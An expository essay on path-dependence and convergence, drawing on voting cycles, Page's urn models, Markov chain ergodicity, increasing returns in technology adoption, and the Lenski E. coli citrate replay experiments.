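# Path-Dependence and Convergence: Do the Endpoints of Belief, Values and History Depend on the Route?

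## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on the path?

A process is path-dependent when its result depends on where it started, the order of its steps or accidents along the way. It is path-independent when every route under consideration leads to the same result. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why a country has its particular laws, railways or keyboards. Philosophers ask whether people who start from different places, or who reason in a different order, would eventually arrive at the same beliefs and values.

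A small voting example can be worked through completely. Three people must choose among options A, B and C. The first ranks A above B above C, the second ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. A chair puts two of the options to a majority vote, then puts the winner against the third option. A majority prefers A to B (the first and third voters), B to C (the first and second), and C to A (the second and third). The chair has three possible agendas.

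| Opening vote | Winner | Final vote | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, by 2 to 1 | A against C | C, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B, by 2 to 1 | B against A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| A against C | C, by 2 to 1 | C against B | B, by 2 to 1 |

The chair can obtain any result by holding the favoured option back until the final vote, even though no voter changes their mind and the votes are counted correctly. This works because each option beats exactly one of the others. The winner of the first vote has already beaten the only option it can beat, so it loses to the one held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses these three rankings to illustrate a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century, in which the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Legislatures do vote in sequences of this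 general kind. Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) defines an agenda as a specified order of votes, and describes one type that English-speaking legislatures generally use and another that is more common in continental Europe.

The same three people could instead grade each option from 0 to 10, with the highest total winning. Suppose the first voter gives A, B and C the grades 10, 6 and 0, the second gives them 0, 10 and 4, and the third gives them 3, 0 and 10. These grades match the original rankings. The totals are 13 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C, whatever order the ballots are added in. B also wins under all three of the chair's agendas if the totals decide each round, because totals rank the options from highest to lowest and so can't produce a cycle.

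The grades do have to stay fixed from round to round. With three options, the Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second. Here it gives A, B and C three points each, and reordering the ballots doesn't break the tie. But if the chair recalculates the points in each round for only the two options being compared, the method becomes majority voting and the circle returns. Order matters in the pairwise vote because each round discards the beaten option and how strongly anyone felt about it, information that would have been relevant to the final choice.

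### Start, order and chance

The claim that an outcome depended on its history can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

An outcome has starting-point dependence if a different start would have changed it. For example, a marble that comes to rest in one valley would have come to rest in another if it had been released on the far side of the ridge. This doesn't require chance events along the way, because the marble's starting point determines its route.

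*Would it change if the same steps came in a different order?* List (2002), *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gives a purer case of order-dependence than the voting agenda, because the motions are the same each time. A cabinet of three considers whether to spend more on education, health and defence, and whether to raise taxes. Each member wants a different two of the three spending increases, so each increase has two supporters, and all three members oppose higher taxes. All agree that the budget can cover any two of the increases without a tax rise, but not all three. If the cabinet votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise, approves the education and health increases, and then has to reject the defence increase. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three increases and is then committed to a tax rise that every member opposes.

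*Would it change with a different chance event?* Over half the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Douglas Puffert, writing on the economic history of path dependence, traces this gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways serving a few mines near Newcastle and kept it when he built railways. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. If Stephenson had learned his trade at other mines, the standard might well be different.

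The political scientist Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, warns against confusing starting points with early accidents. In a deterministic system the starting point fixes everything that follows, whereas an early chance event usually only changes the probabilities of later outcomes. His example is the common law, where courts give weight to past decisions but sometimes overturn them.

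Page also distinguishes processes in which the order of events matters from those in which only the number and kind of events matter. For example, jurors might announce their opinions one after another. If each juror is swayed only by how many earlier jurors said "guilty", the earlier opinions affect the verdict but their order does not. If a juror gives extra weight to whoever spoke first, order matters too. Page uses "path dependence" only for the second case and calls the first "phat dependence", with the letters scrambled because order doesn't matter. Most writers use "path dependence" for both.

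### The next step and the long run

Page's most useful distinction is between two ways a process can depend on its history. If *x*ₜ is the outcome in period *t* and *h*ₜ is the history up to then, the next outcome is *x*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ(*h*ₜ), where the function *G*ₜ may give either a definite result or a set of probabilities. A process shows *outcome dependence* if the outcome in a given period depends on earlier outcomes (Page also includes dependence on the date itself). It shows *equilibrium dependence* if the long-run distribution of outcomes, or how often each one occurs over a very long time, depends on earlier outcomes.

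Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, because history can change the long run only by changing the outcomes of individual periods. The converse is false, since history can affect the outcome in every period without affecting the long run.

Page's example comes from the political scientist John Ferejohn's account of early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office without real competition. Each outcome depended on the previous one, since who held a seat next depended on who had just held it. But over time each man held the seat about equally often, whoever went first. Three men in strict rotation would each serve 100 of the first 300 terms.

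In a perfectly strict rotation, the holder of the 300th term, or even the three-millionth, depends on who held the first. Page can still speak of a single equilibrium because he counts how the terms are divided among the men. He considers a narrower definition, which would require the probabilities for each separate period to settle down, but sets it aside because it would exclude processes that end in a repeating cycle.

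People who say that history matters generally mean that it matters in the long run. Page objects that their evidence often shows only that one event influenced the next, which is compatible with a single eventual result. A theorem about random processes gives conditions under which the long-run distribution is the same from every starting point. Usage also varies on this point. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which early conditions continue to matter, and calls a process "outcome-dependent" when recent history is what matters.

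### Senses of convergence

The word "convergence" is similarly loose. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of some event at 10% and 90%, and after some years of reading and arguing, one settles at 30% and the other at 70%. Each forecaster's opinion has converged in the sense that it has stopped changing. The two opinions have also converged in the sense that they are closer together, 40 points apart instead of 80, though they have not converged on the same answer.

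Settling down is therefore weak evidence of a common endpoint. Page describes an urn of coloured balls in which every run settles on a steady mix of colours, but the mix differs from run to run. Agreement also doesn't require settling, since the two forecasters might come to share an opinion and then keep revising it together every week.

An observer who knows only that the gap between the forecasters has narrowed every year so far cannot tell whether they will ever agree. If the gap after *t* years is 80/2ᵗ points, it runs 80, 40, 20, 10 and shrinks towards zero. If it is 40 + 40/2ᵗ, it runs 80, 60, 50, 45 and never falls below 40. To tell which kind of gap it is, the observer needs some account of why the forecasters are changing their views.

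### How finely, and how long?

Whether an outcome depends on the path also varies with how the outcome is described. In the voting example, each agenda elects a different option, so which option wins depends on the path. But under every agenda, two of the three voters prefer the same rival to the winner. If the outcome is described only as whether a majority would vote to replace the winner, it is the same under every agenda.

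The same is largely true of railway gauge. Companies whose lines connect save money by sharing a gauge, so neighbouring railways tend to match, and they might have done so from many different beginnings. But an explanation of why they match at 4 feet 8½ inches has to include Stephenson. Page offers a similar conjecture about the American West. Where people settled in 1852 depended on where others had moved in the previous three years, but he thinks California might well be the most populous state today even if nobody had found gold at Sutter's mill.

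Whether an outcome counts as path-dependent can be settled just by describing it in enough detail or vaguely enough. Two different histories will leave some difference behind, if only in the archives, so nearly every outcome is path-dependent when described completely. No outcome is path-dependent under a description as vague as "some people lived somewhere". A claim of path-dependence therefore has content only if it specifies which differences count.

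Whether an outcome depends on the path can also depend on how long we wait before checking. A firm may keep an obsolete machine running because it has already paid for it. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts no longer than the machine. By contrast, the choice of a railway gauge still has an effect after a century, even though none of the original equipment built to it remains in use. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still there.

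The longest view is not necessarily the best one. Some processes would lose all trace of their beginnings only after running for longer than anyone who cares about the result will live. Page makes a similar point about processes with a huge number of possible states, where the eventual distribution may be less informative than the recent past.

### Lock-in and contingency

*Lock-in* is a large and lasting reduction in the range of outcomes that remain likely. An outcome is *contingent* if it could easily not have happened had history gone differently.

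A model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert sets out, contains both contingency and lock-in. Two techniques, A and B, compete for users, some of whom prefer A and some B. A user who prefers B initially gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every ten previous adopters of a technique add 1 to its payoff. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the users who initially preferred B get a higher payoff from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Which technique first gains such a lead depends on who happens to adopt early.

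Contingency and lock-in don't always occur together, and neither is the same as path-dependence. If a parliament's standing rules have always fixed the order of votes, the result may depend on that order without being contingent, because there was never much chance of another order. If A were so much the better technique that it would have pulled ahead whoever came first, its victory would be locked in but not contingent.

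### Why the question arises for values

People's moral views can also depend on the order in which they meet arguments, because they commit themselves to some conclusions early and judge later arguments partly by whether they fit. List describes a person who finds four claims plausible when he considers each alone: young people should be free to plan their lives after school; if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. Suppose he never gives up a claim he has accepted. If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable, and later has to deny that its effect on crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable, and later has to deny that young people should be free to plan their lives. He has the same initial inclinations and reasons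 validly in both cases.

List proves that someone who reasons in this way can reach opposite conclusions exactly when their initial inclinations cannot all be true together. A consistent person therefore avoids the problem, but few people have checked their moral inclinations against one another. The result also depends heavily on the rule that earlier commitments override later inclinations. People willing to reopen old questions might find the conflict and resolve it the same way whichever question they considered first, but they might not.

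Advising a person to act on the values he would hold after careful reflection assumes that there is one such set of values. If there is, his upbringing and the order of his reading affect only how long he takes to reach it. Otherwise, List's reasoner can follow the advice faithfully and still not know whether to vote for national service.

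## When do different paths lead to the same endpoint?

Different routes lead to the same endpoint when the effects of early events wear off, and to different endpoints when those effects last or grow. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) illustrates both cases with urns of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, returns it, and may then add more balls according to a rule. Successive draws can stand for the institutions a society adopts over time, with maroon for those that rely on markets and brown for those that rely on bureaucracies.

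### Three urns

The three urns below all start with one maroon and one brown ball.

| Urn | Added after each draw | Chance of maroon after three maroon draws and one brown | Long-run share of maroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 in every run |
| Pólya | A ball of the colour drawn | 2/3 | Differs from run to run |
| Balancing | A ball of the other colour | 1/3 | 1/2 in every run |

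The contents of a Bernoulli urn never change, so a streak of maroon draws doesn't affect the chance of drawing brown next. The streak's effect on the overall share of maroon also shrinks as the number of draws grows. An urn that starts with three maroon balls and seven brown ones would give maroon 30% of the time, so the long-run share depends on the starting contents but not on the draws that follow.

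The Pólya urn does change. Suppose the first four draws are maroon, maroon, maroon, brown. The chance of the first maroon is 1/2. There are then two maroon balls out of three, then three out of four, and finally one brown ball out of five. The probability of the whole sequence is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 6/120 = 1/20.

If the brown ball comes first and the three maroon balls follow, the probability is

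1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 6/120 = 1/20.

The denominators match because the urn gains one ball per draw, whichever colour is drawn. The numerators are the same numbers in a different order, with 1, 2 and 3 for the successive maroon draws and 1 for the brown draw. In general, any particular sequence of *a* maroon and *b* brown draws has probability *a*!*b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!, where *a*! means 1 × 2 × … × *a*.

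Both sequences also leave the urn with four maroon balls and two brown ones, so the chances for all later draws are the same. Page therefore classes the Pólya urn as "phat"-dependent, meaning that the order of the draws doesn't matter.

The equal probabilities don't hold for every path-dependent process. In the balancing urn, the sequence that ends with brown has probability 1/30 and the one that begins with brown has probability 1/15. But both leave two maroon balls and four brown ones, so the order makes no difference to what follows.

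### Why the Pólya urn ends in different places

Three maroon draws and one brown can come in four orders, each with probability 1/20, so the chance of getting exactly three maroon balls in four draws is 1/5. The chances of getting none, one, two and four are also 1/5 each. By contrast, four tosses of a fair coin give two heads and two tails with probability 6/16, and four heads with probability only 1/16. In the Pólya urn, lopsided results are as likely as even ones, however long the drawing goes on. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of maroon balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

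The share of maroon balls still settles down in each run. Once the urn holds 100 balls, adding another changes the share by less than a percentage point, and later balls change it even less. Nothing pulls the share towards a particular value. If 80 of the 100 balls are maroon, the next ball added will be maroon with probability 80%, so on average the share stays at 80%.

In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller (2024) simulated 500 runs of 200 draws each. The final shares were spread almost evenly, so the more common colour's share could lie anywhere between 50% and 100%, and it averaged about 75%. Adding three balls after each draw instead of one made balanced results rarer, since the first draw then takes one colour to four-fifths of the urn instead of two-thirds. Starting with many balls of each colour made balanced results more common and kept the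 final shares close to the initial ones.

The final share of each colour in a Pólya urn depends on chance draws, especially the early ones, but not on their order. If the first ball is maroon, the expected final share of maroon is 2/3, and if it is brown, 1/3. The colour of the hundredth ball changes the expected final share by only about one percentage point. The first draw has a large effect because it changes the likely colours of all the later ones. Once the later colours are known, it counts for one ball, like any other draw.

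Page thinks that social scientists have relied too heavily on this urn as a model of history. He doubts that a biography of George Washington would explain equally well why Washington freed his slaves if its pages were read in random order. To make order matter, he adds 1 ball after the first draw, 2 after the second, 4 after the third and so on, always of the colour just drawn. The draws maroon, brown, maroon, maroon, brown then leave 14 maroon balls and 19 brown ones, and no other sequence produces those numbers. If the three maroon draws had all come first, there would be 8 maroon balls and 25 brown ones, and the chance of drawing maroon next would be 24% instead of 42%.

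The shares in that urn never settle, because each new draw counts as much as all the earlier draws combined. Page's "Burden of History" urn gives the earliest draws the most weight, so their order does affect the long-run shares. The person drawing keeps adding balls to match the earlier draws, in such numbers that the first draw eventually determines the colour of about half the balls, the second about a quarter, and so on. The final share of maroon lies between 1/2 and 3/4 if the first two draws are maroon then brown, and between 1/4 and 1/2 if they are brown then maroon.

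### Copying the majority and avoiding it

*On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics* (Dosi and Kaniovski, 1994) reviews a more general family of urns, in which the chance of adding a ball of a given colour can be any function *f* of that colour's current share *x*. The share tends to rise when *f*(*x*) is greater than *x* and to fall when it is smaller. If *f* is a smooth curve, the share can settle only where *f*(*x*) equals *x*, and it won't settle at a point from which small departures tend to grow.

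In the Pólya urn, *f*(*x*) = *x*, so any share can last. In the balancing urn, *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, which equals *x* only at one half. If 60% of the balls are maroon, the next ball added has a 40% chance of being maroon, so the share of maroon tends to fall.

In one of their examples, people choose between two technologies. Each newcomer asks an odd number of existing users which one they have and copies the majority. If 60% of all users have technology A and the newcomer asks three of them, the chance that most of the three have A is 64.8%. A's share therefore tends to rise, and in the end one technology takes the whole market. At an even split, neither technology's share tends to grow, but the market has no chance of settling there. If A begins with more users than B, A is more likely to win, though B still may.

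If newcomers choose against the majority, the opposite happens. When A has a 60% share, it has a 35.2% chance of gaining the next user, and the market moves towards an even split whoever comes first. Both rules use the same information about past choices.

A population's endpoint can also depend only partly on its path. Dosi and Kaniovski imagine people who won't buy a touch-tone telephone when hardly any of their friends have one, but who want an old rotary telephone when nearly all their friends have touch-tone ones. Early accidents decide whether the touch-tone telephone disappears or settles at a share of somewhat more than half, but its final share is the same in every run where it survives.

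### The ergodic theorem

An urn that keeps filling up never returns to an earlier condition. Many other processes move among a fixed list of states: a machine is working or broken, and a seat in parliament belongs to one of a few parties. A process is *state-dependent*, or a Markov chain, if the chances for the next step depend only on the present state and not on how the process reached it. The ergodic theorem says that a state-dependent process has a single long-run distribution if it meets three conditions:

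- It has finitely many states.
- The chances of moving from one state to another stay the same over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other by some sequence of steps, however unlikely.

The share of time that the process spends in each state then approaches the same figure wherever it starts.

The start may still affect each period, as it does in the strict rotation of office described in the previous section. For the chances in each period to settle down, the process must also be *aperiodic*, which means that the numbers of steps in which it can return to a state have no common divisor greater than 1. The lecture notes *Section 11 Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* give the example of a process that swaps between two states at every step, and so can return to a state only after an even number of steps. A process that meets the other conditions is aperiodic if it has some chance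 of staying put in at least one state. Page doesn't need this condition, because he counts a repeating cycle as an equilibrium.

The proof in *Section 11 Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* shows why the starting point stops mattering by comparing two copies of the process. One starts in a chosen state, and the other starts in a state picked at random from the long-run distribution. They move independently until they occupy the same state at the same time, which is certain to happen eventually. From then on, they face identical chances, so we can let them make identical moves. The second copy has followed the long-run distribution all along, so the first now follows it too. The argument fails for the swapping process because two copies that start in opposite states never meet.

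So history can matter in the long run only if at least one of the three conditions fails. Page considers this a demanding standard. To show that a process violates the reachability condition, for example, a historian has to establish that no sequence of events leads from one situation to another. A failed condition makes path-dependence possible but doesn't guarantee it. The balancing urn has no limit on how many balls it can hold, yet it still ends at half and half.

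Two more of Page's urns show that discarding the past doesn't guarantee a common endpoint, because it also matters whether the urn can return to earlier combinations. In the first, each added ball matches the colour drawn, as in the Pólya urn, but stays for only a fixed number of draws, while the two original balls stay permanently. This urn can hold only finitely many combinations and can return to any of them, so early luck has no effect on the long run. The second urn starts with five balls of each colour, and each added ball replaces the oldest one. It keeps nothing from the distant past either, but once the last ball of a colour has gone, nobody can draw that colour again, and one colour eventually fills the urn.

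It's not always obvious what the states are. If we define a process's state as everything that has happened so far, the process is state-dependent by definition, but the number of states grows without limit and the theorem doesn't apply. Shalizi (2009), in *Chaos, Complexity, and Inference (36-462) Lecture 23*, lists possible replies to a claim of path-dependence. One is that the process is really state-dependent, and another is that it is state-dependent in its details, but the quantities we observe give only imperfect information about those details. For example, two patients may have the same blood pressure today, but a doctor may predict their health better by knowing which of them has had high blood pressure for years, possibly because those years damaged that patient's arteries. If the doctor could examine the arteries directly, knowing the history might not improve the prediction.

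### A seat that changes hands

Suppose a seat in parliament always belongs to either the Red party or the Blue party. At each election, the party holding the seat keeps it with probability 0.9 if that party is Red and 0.8 if it is Blue.

Over a long period, the seat must pass from Red to Blue about as often as from Blue to Red. If Red holds it for a share *r* of the time, then 0.1*r* = 0.2(1 − *r*), so *r* = 2/3. Red's spells in office last ten terms on average and Blue's last five, which gives the same share.

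The effect of the starting point shrinks with each election. If Red's chance of holding the seat after one election is *p*, its chance after the next is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.7*p*. So if two histories give Red different chances now, the difference between them will be 0.7 times as large after one more election.

| Elections later | Red's chance if Red starts | Red's chance if Blue starts | Difference (percentage points) |
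|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| 2 | 83% | 34% | 49 |
| 3 | 78.1% | 43.8% | 34.3 |
| 5 | 72.3% | 55.5% | 16.8 |
| 10 | 67.6% | 64.8% | 2.8 |

The seat keeps changing hands, though the current holder always has an advantage at the next election. In the terms of the previous section, this is outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence.

### Lock-in with one endpoint or several

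Now suppose that Red abolishes elections as soon as it wins the seat. Its probability of keeping the seat rises from 0.9 to 1, and Red's tenure becomes an *absorbing state*, one that the process can never leave. A Blue incumbent still loses each election with probability 0.2, so it has about an 11% chance of surviving ten elections and a 1% chance of surviving twenty. Red eventually holds the seat permanently, whichever party starts with it. The outcome is locked in but not path-dependent, because the starting party affects only how long Red takes to win the seat.

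If both parties would abolish elections, there are two absorbing states, and whichever party starts with the seat keeps it. The outcome is then both locked in and path-dependent. Page's "Founder" urn works the same way, except that the winner is random. Someone draws a single ball and permanently removes the other colour.

A gambler's fortune is a less abrupt example. She bets £1 at a time on a fair coin and stops when she has £10 or nothing. She has a 30% chance of finishing with £10 if she starts with £3, and a 70% chance if she starts with £7. In both cases she plays for 21 tosses on average. The amount she starts with and the tosses both affect which end she reaches, but once she has £10 or nothing, neither makes any further difference.

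The order of events can also determine which absorbing state a process reaches. In another of Page's urns, someone draws and replaces balls until the same colour comes up three times in a row, then removes the other colour. The draws maroon, maroon, brown, maroon leave both colours in the urn, but the same draws in the order brown, maroon, maroon, maroon mean that brown is removed. Page intends this as a simplified model of people who ignore their own information and follow those who chose before them.

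A process can be locked into a set of states and still keep moving between them. *Section 11 Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* describes a process with three states, where one is absorbing and the other two lead only to each other or back to themselves. If the process starts in either of those two, it moves between them forever, spending 8/17 of its time in one and 9/17 in the other. An observer would see it keep changing and might not notice that it never visits the third state.

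### Increasing returns

A choice has *increasing returns* when its benefits grow as more people make it. For instance, a computer program may become more useful as its users exchange files, or cheaper to produce as its maker gains experience. In Arthur's model of competing techniques, described in the previous section, increasing returns turn a small early lead into a permanent one. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller find some form of positive feedback in most, if not all, concise arguments about path-dependence. In their account, chance events matter most at the beginning, feedback then narrows the possibilities, and the system eventually locks in to a dominant standard.

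Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for different long-run results. By his definition, an urn has increasing returns if drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

To show that increasing returns aren't sufficient for path dependence, Page starts with an urn containing one maroon ball and two brown ones. After a maroon draw, someone adds one ball of each colour. After a brown draw in period *t*, they add 2ᵗ brown balls. Both colours have increasing returns, since a maroon first draw raises the chance of maroon from 1/3 to 2/5 and a brown first draw raises the chance of brown from 2/3 to 4/5. But brown grows so much faster that its share approaches 100% in every run. Page believes petrol cars won in a similar way. A century ago, electric and steam cars also became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric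 cars initially outsold petrol ones. But most Americans lived in rural areas, and petrol was much easier to get to a farm than electricity. Page thinks petrol would win almost every time if history were rerun, but he doesn't test this conjecture.

Page uses an urn with four colours to argue that path dependence doesn't require increasing returns. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, drawing maroon adds red, drawing green adds brown, and drawing brown adds green. Each draw makes its own colour less likely next time, so by Page's definition there are no increasing returns. But if red and maroon count as one colour, and green and brown as another, the process is a Pólya urn, so the combined share of red and maroon varies from run to run. Page compares this to institutions that support each other, where adopting one makes a different one more attractive.

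A defender of the usual view could reply that the red and maroon pair does have increasing returns, and that painting the balls only makes this visible. This seems right, so the example works only against a narrow definition. Page gives a better example in a footnote. An urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and someone draws and discards 19 of them. The last ball stays in the urn and is drawn in every later round. Each maroon ball drawn in the first 19 rounds makes maroon less likely in the next round, yet in the long run every draw is the same colour.

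### Exclusion

Page thinks the more basic cause of path-dependence is often that one choice reduces the value of another. He illustrates this with five people, numbered 1 to 5, who can buy typewriters with either of two keyboard layouts for $5 each. Person *i* initially values each kind at 2*i* dollars, and salespeople keep returning with one kind or the other.

First suppose that each sale of a layout adds $2 to everyone's value for that layout and doesn't change their value for the other layout. Persons 3, 4 and 5 are willing to buy from the beginning. The layout is worth $6 to person 2 after one sale and to person 1 after two. Everyone eventually owns both kinds of typewriter, whichever sold first, so the outcome isn't path-dependent even though there are increasing returns.

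Suppose instead that each sale of a layout lowers everyone's value for the other layout by $2. If persons 5, 4 and 3 all buy the first layout, nobody will ever buy the second. But if person 5 buys the first layout and person 4 buys the second, person 3 values each at $4 and buys neither. Person 5 then also buys the second layout, and sales stop there. The two sequences end with different typewriters in use.

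The first case depends on people being willing to own two typewriters. Page notes that if each person can buy only one, the result becomes path-dependent again, because buying one layout rules out buying the other. Each user in Arthur's model also adopts only one technique, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Increasing returns can magnify an early lead, but the lead wouldn't keep the rival out if people could easily have both. Page applies this reasoning to the QWERTY keyboard, whose history economists dispute.

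Page makes a related point about decisions made one at a time. Suppose a government considers three projects. Each would lose 5 on its own, but each pair would produce an extra benefit of 6. The government rejects the first and second when they arise. When the third arises, it can go back and approve all three for a total gain of 3, whatever order they came in. He proves that when projects only help each other, a government that reconsiders its rejections this way always arrives at the best set of projects.

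The order of proposals can affect the outcome when projects interfere with each other and approvals are final. Suppose a bridge is worth 4, a tunnel is worth 6, and building both wastes 10. A government that approves whatever looks worthwhile at the time will build the bridge if someone proposes it first, then turn down the better tunnel. If it could cancel the bridge at no cost, it would end up with the tunnel whichever was proposed first.

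### Sensitivity to initial conditions

A deterministic process, one without chance events, is *sensitive to initial conditions* if a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, discarding any whole-number part each time. If we start from 0.1 and 0.1001, the difference of 0.0001 doubles at each of the first ten steps, after which the values are 0.4 and 0.5024. One step later, they are 0.8 and 0.0048.

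The share of time the sequence spends in each range is the same for almost every starting number, even though its value at a late step depends on the exact start. The sequence spends half its time below 0.5, a quarter below 0.25, and so on. There are exceptions, such as 1/3, which leads to an endless alternation between 1/3 and 2/3.

The reverse combination is also possible. The endpoint of the marble in the previous section depends on its starting point, but a small change in the starting point doesn't change the endpoint unless the marble starts close to the ridge.

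In a random process such as the Pólya urn, by contrast, two runs with the same starting contents can end with very different shares of each color, so measuring those contents more carefully would not help predict the result.

### Slow convergence

Convergence can become much slower without any change in the endpoint. If Red keeps the seat with probability 0.999 and Blue with probability 0.998, instead of 0.9 and 0.8, the long-run shares are still 2/3 and 1/3. But the effect of the starting point is now multiplied by 0.997 at each election, so it takes 231 elections to fall by half, or more than nine centuries with an election every four years.

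Processes with many states can converge slowly even when they change constantly. Suppose 1,000 lily pads form a ring, and every minute a frog jumps one pad left, jumps one pad right or stays put, each with probability 1/3. It takes more than 120,000 minutes, or nearly three months, before the frog is about equally likely to be on any pad. In the market where newcomers choose against the majority, the typical distance from an even split is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adopters, so halving it takes four times as many adopters.

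Observation alone may therefore not reveal whether a difference is permanent. Suppose a historian has a century of records, covering 25 elections, for two seats that Red held at the start. Red keeps one seat with probability 0.999 at each election and can never lose the other. There is a 97.5% chance that the records for the two seats are identical. To tell them apart, the historian would have to check whether the electoral rules give Blue any way of winning.

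## How can we tell whether history could have ended differently?

History runs only once, so a claim that its result depended on the path is a claim about runs that nobody has observed. We can learn little about those runs from the one that happened. Suppose one historian thinks an outcome was certain and another thinks it had an even chance. If the outcome occurs, that favours certainty by odds of only 2 to 1. If ten independent runs from the same start all ended the same way, the odds would be more than 1,000 to 1, and a single run that ended differently would rule certainty out.

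Biologists can run the same process more than once by restarting populations of bacteria, and sociologists can do so by sending people to separate copies of a website. Economic historians who study keyboards or railways have only one history and must rely on comparisons within it.

### Replaying evolution

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" to the distant past and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear in a million replays. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, draws the opposite conclusion from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. In his view, "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." One of his examples in *Evolution* (2010) is the motor that drives the tail of many swimming microbes. It evolved independently in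 bacteria and in archaea, a distinct group of single-celled organisms.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described two different replay experiments. In one, the replay starts from identical conditions, so a different result must come from chance events along the way. In the other, someone changes a small detail at the outset, so a different result may instead show that the outcome depends on the starting point. Gould thought nobody could perform either experiment, but biologists have since done both on a small scale.

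The longest-running replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population, which they can later revive. All 12 populations now grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. They have acquired mutations in many of the same genes, but rarely the same change to the DNA. Most are about equally fit in glucose, but their fitness differs considerably on other foods.

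By far the largest difference involves citrate. The liquid also contains plenty of it, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew to several times its former size. None of the other 11 had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

That result could mean that the ability depended on the population's earlier history, or that it required only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving frozen samples from many points in the successful population's past. If only a rare mutation was needed, old samples should produce citrate users as often as recent ones, but if earlier mutations had made the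 ability easier to evolve, recent samples should produce them more often.

| Replay | Cultures | New citrate users | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 |
| Citrate plates, watched for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 |
| More citrate plates, watched for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 |

All 17 came from generation 20,000 or later. The largest replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2,000 of its 2,800 cultures came from those later generations. If every culture had been equally likely to succeed, there was about a 7% chance that all eight successes would fall among them. But across all three replays, the probability of so strong a tendency towards later samples was below 1 in 10,000 on the same assumption. The team also found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor. An unrelated mutation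 arose at the same rate in the later bacteria as in the ancestor, so the later bacteria had not simply become more prone to mutation.

The earlier history made citrate use possible but not likely. Even among the 2,000 later cultures, only eight produced it. Similarly, a historian who learned that some event was necessary for a revolution would still not know whether that event made the revolution inevitable.

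*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) identified the final step. *E. coli* has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication placed a copy of it next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. By then the population had split into three branches that lived side by side. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from the branch where citrate use first arose could evolve it again, compared with 4 of the 152 clones from the other two branches. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations had helped, one before the branches separated and one afterwards. When they inserted many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor, it grew on citrate, but poorly.

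Timing also mattered. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that citrate use would have given the ancestor a slight advantage. But early on, other bacteria were acquiring mutations that greatly improved their growth on glucose, and a rare citrate user could not have competed with them. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly useful again only after further mutations, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve. The same mutation could therefore fail or succeed depending on what had come before it, which is order-dependence in the strict sense.

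Different histories don't always have such lasting effects. Blount and colleagues' 2018 review describes an experiment in which Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone and fed them another sugar, maltose. At first the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were much more alike in fitness.

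The review covers 51 laboratory studies. Repeated results are common, more so for overall fitness than for the underlying traits and genes. Populations with similar ancestors tend to evolve in similar ways. Those that have been apart for longer, or in more different conditions, converge less. Later experiments also give mixed results. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both this parallelism and frequent dependence on earlier mutations. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) found that history restricted how *E. coli* could diversify.

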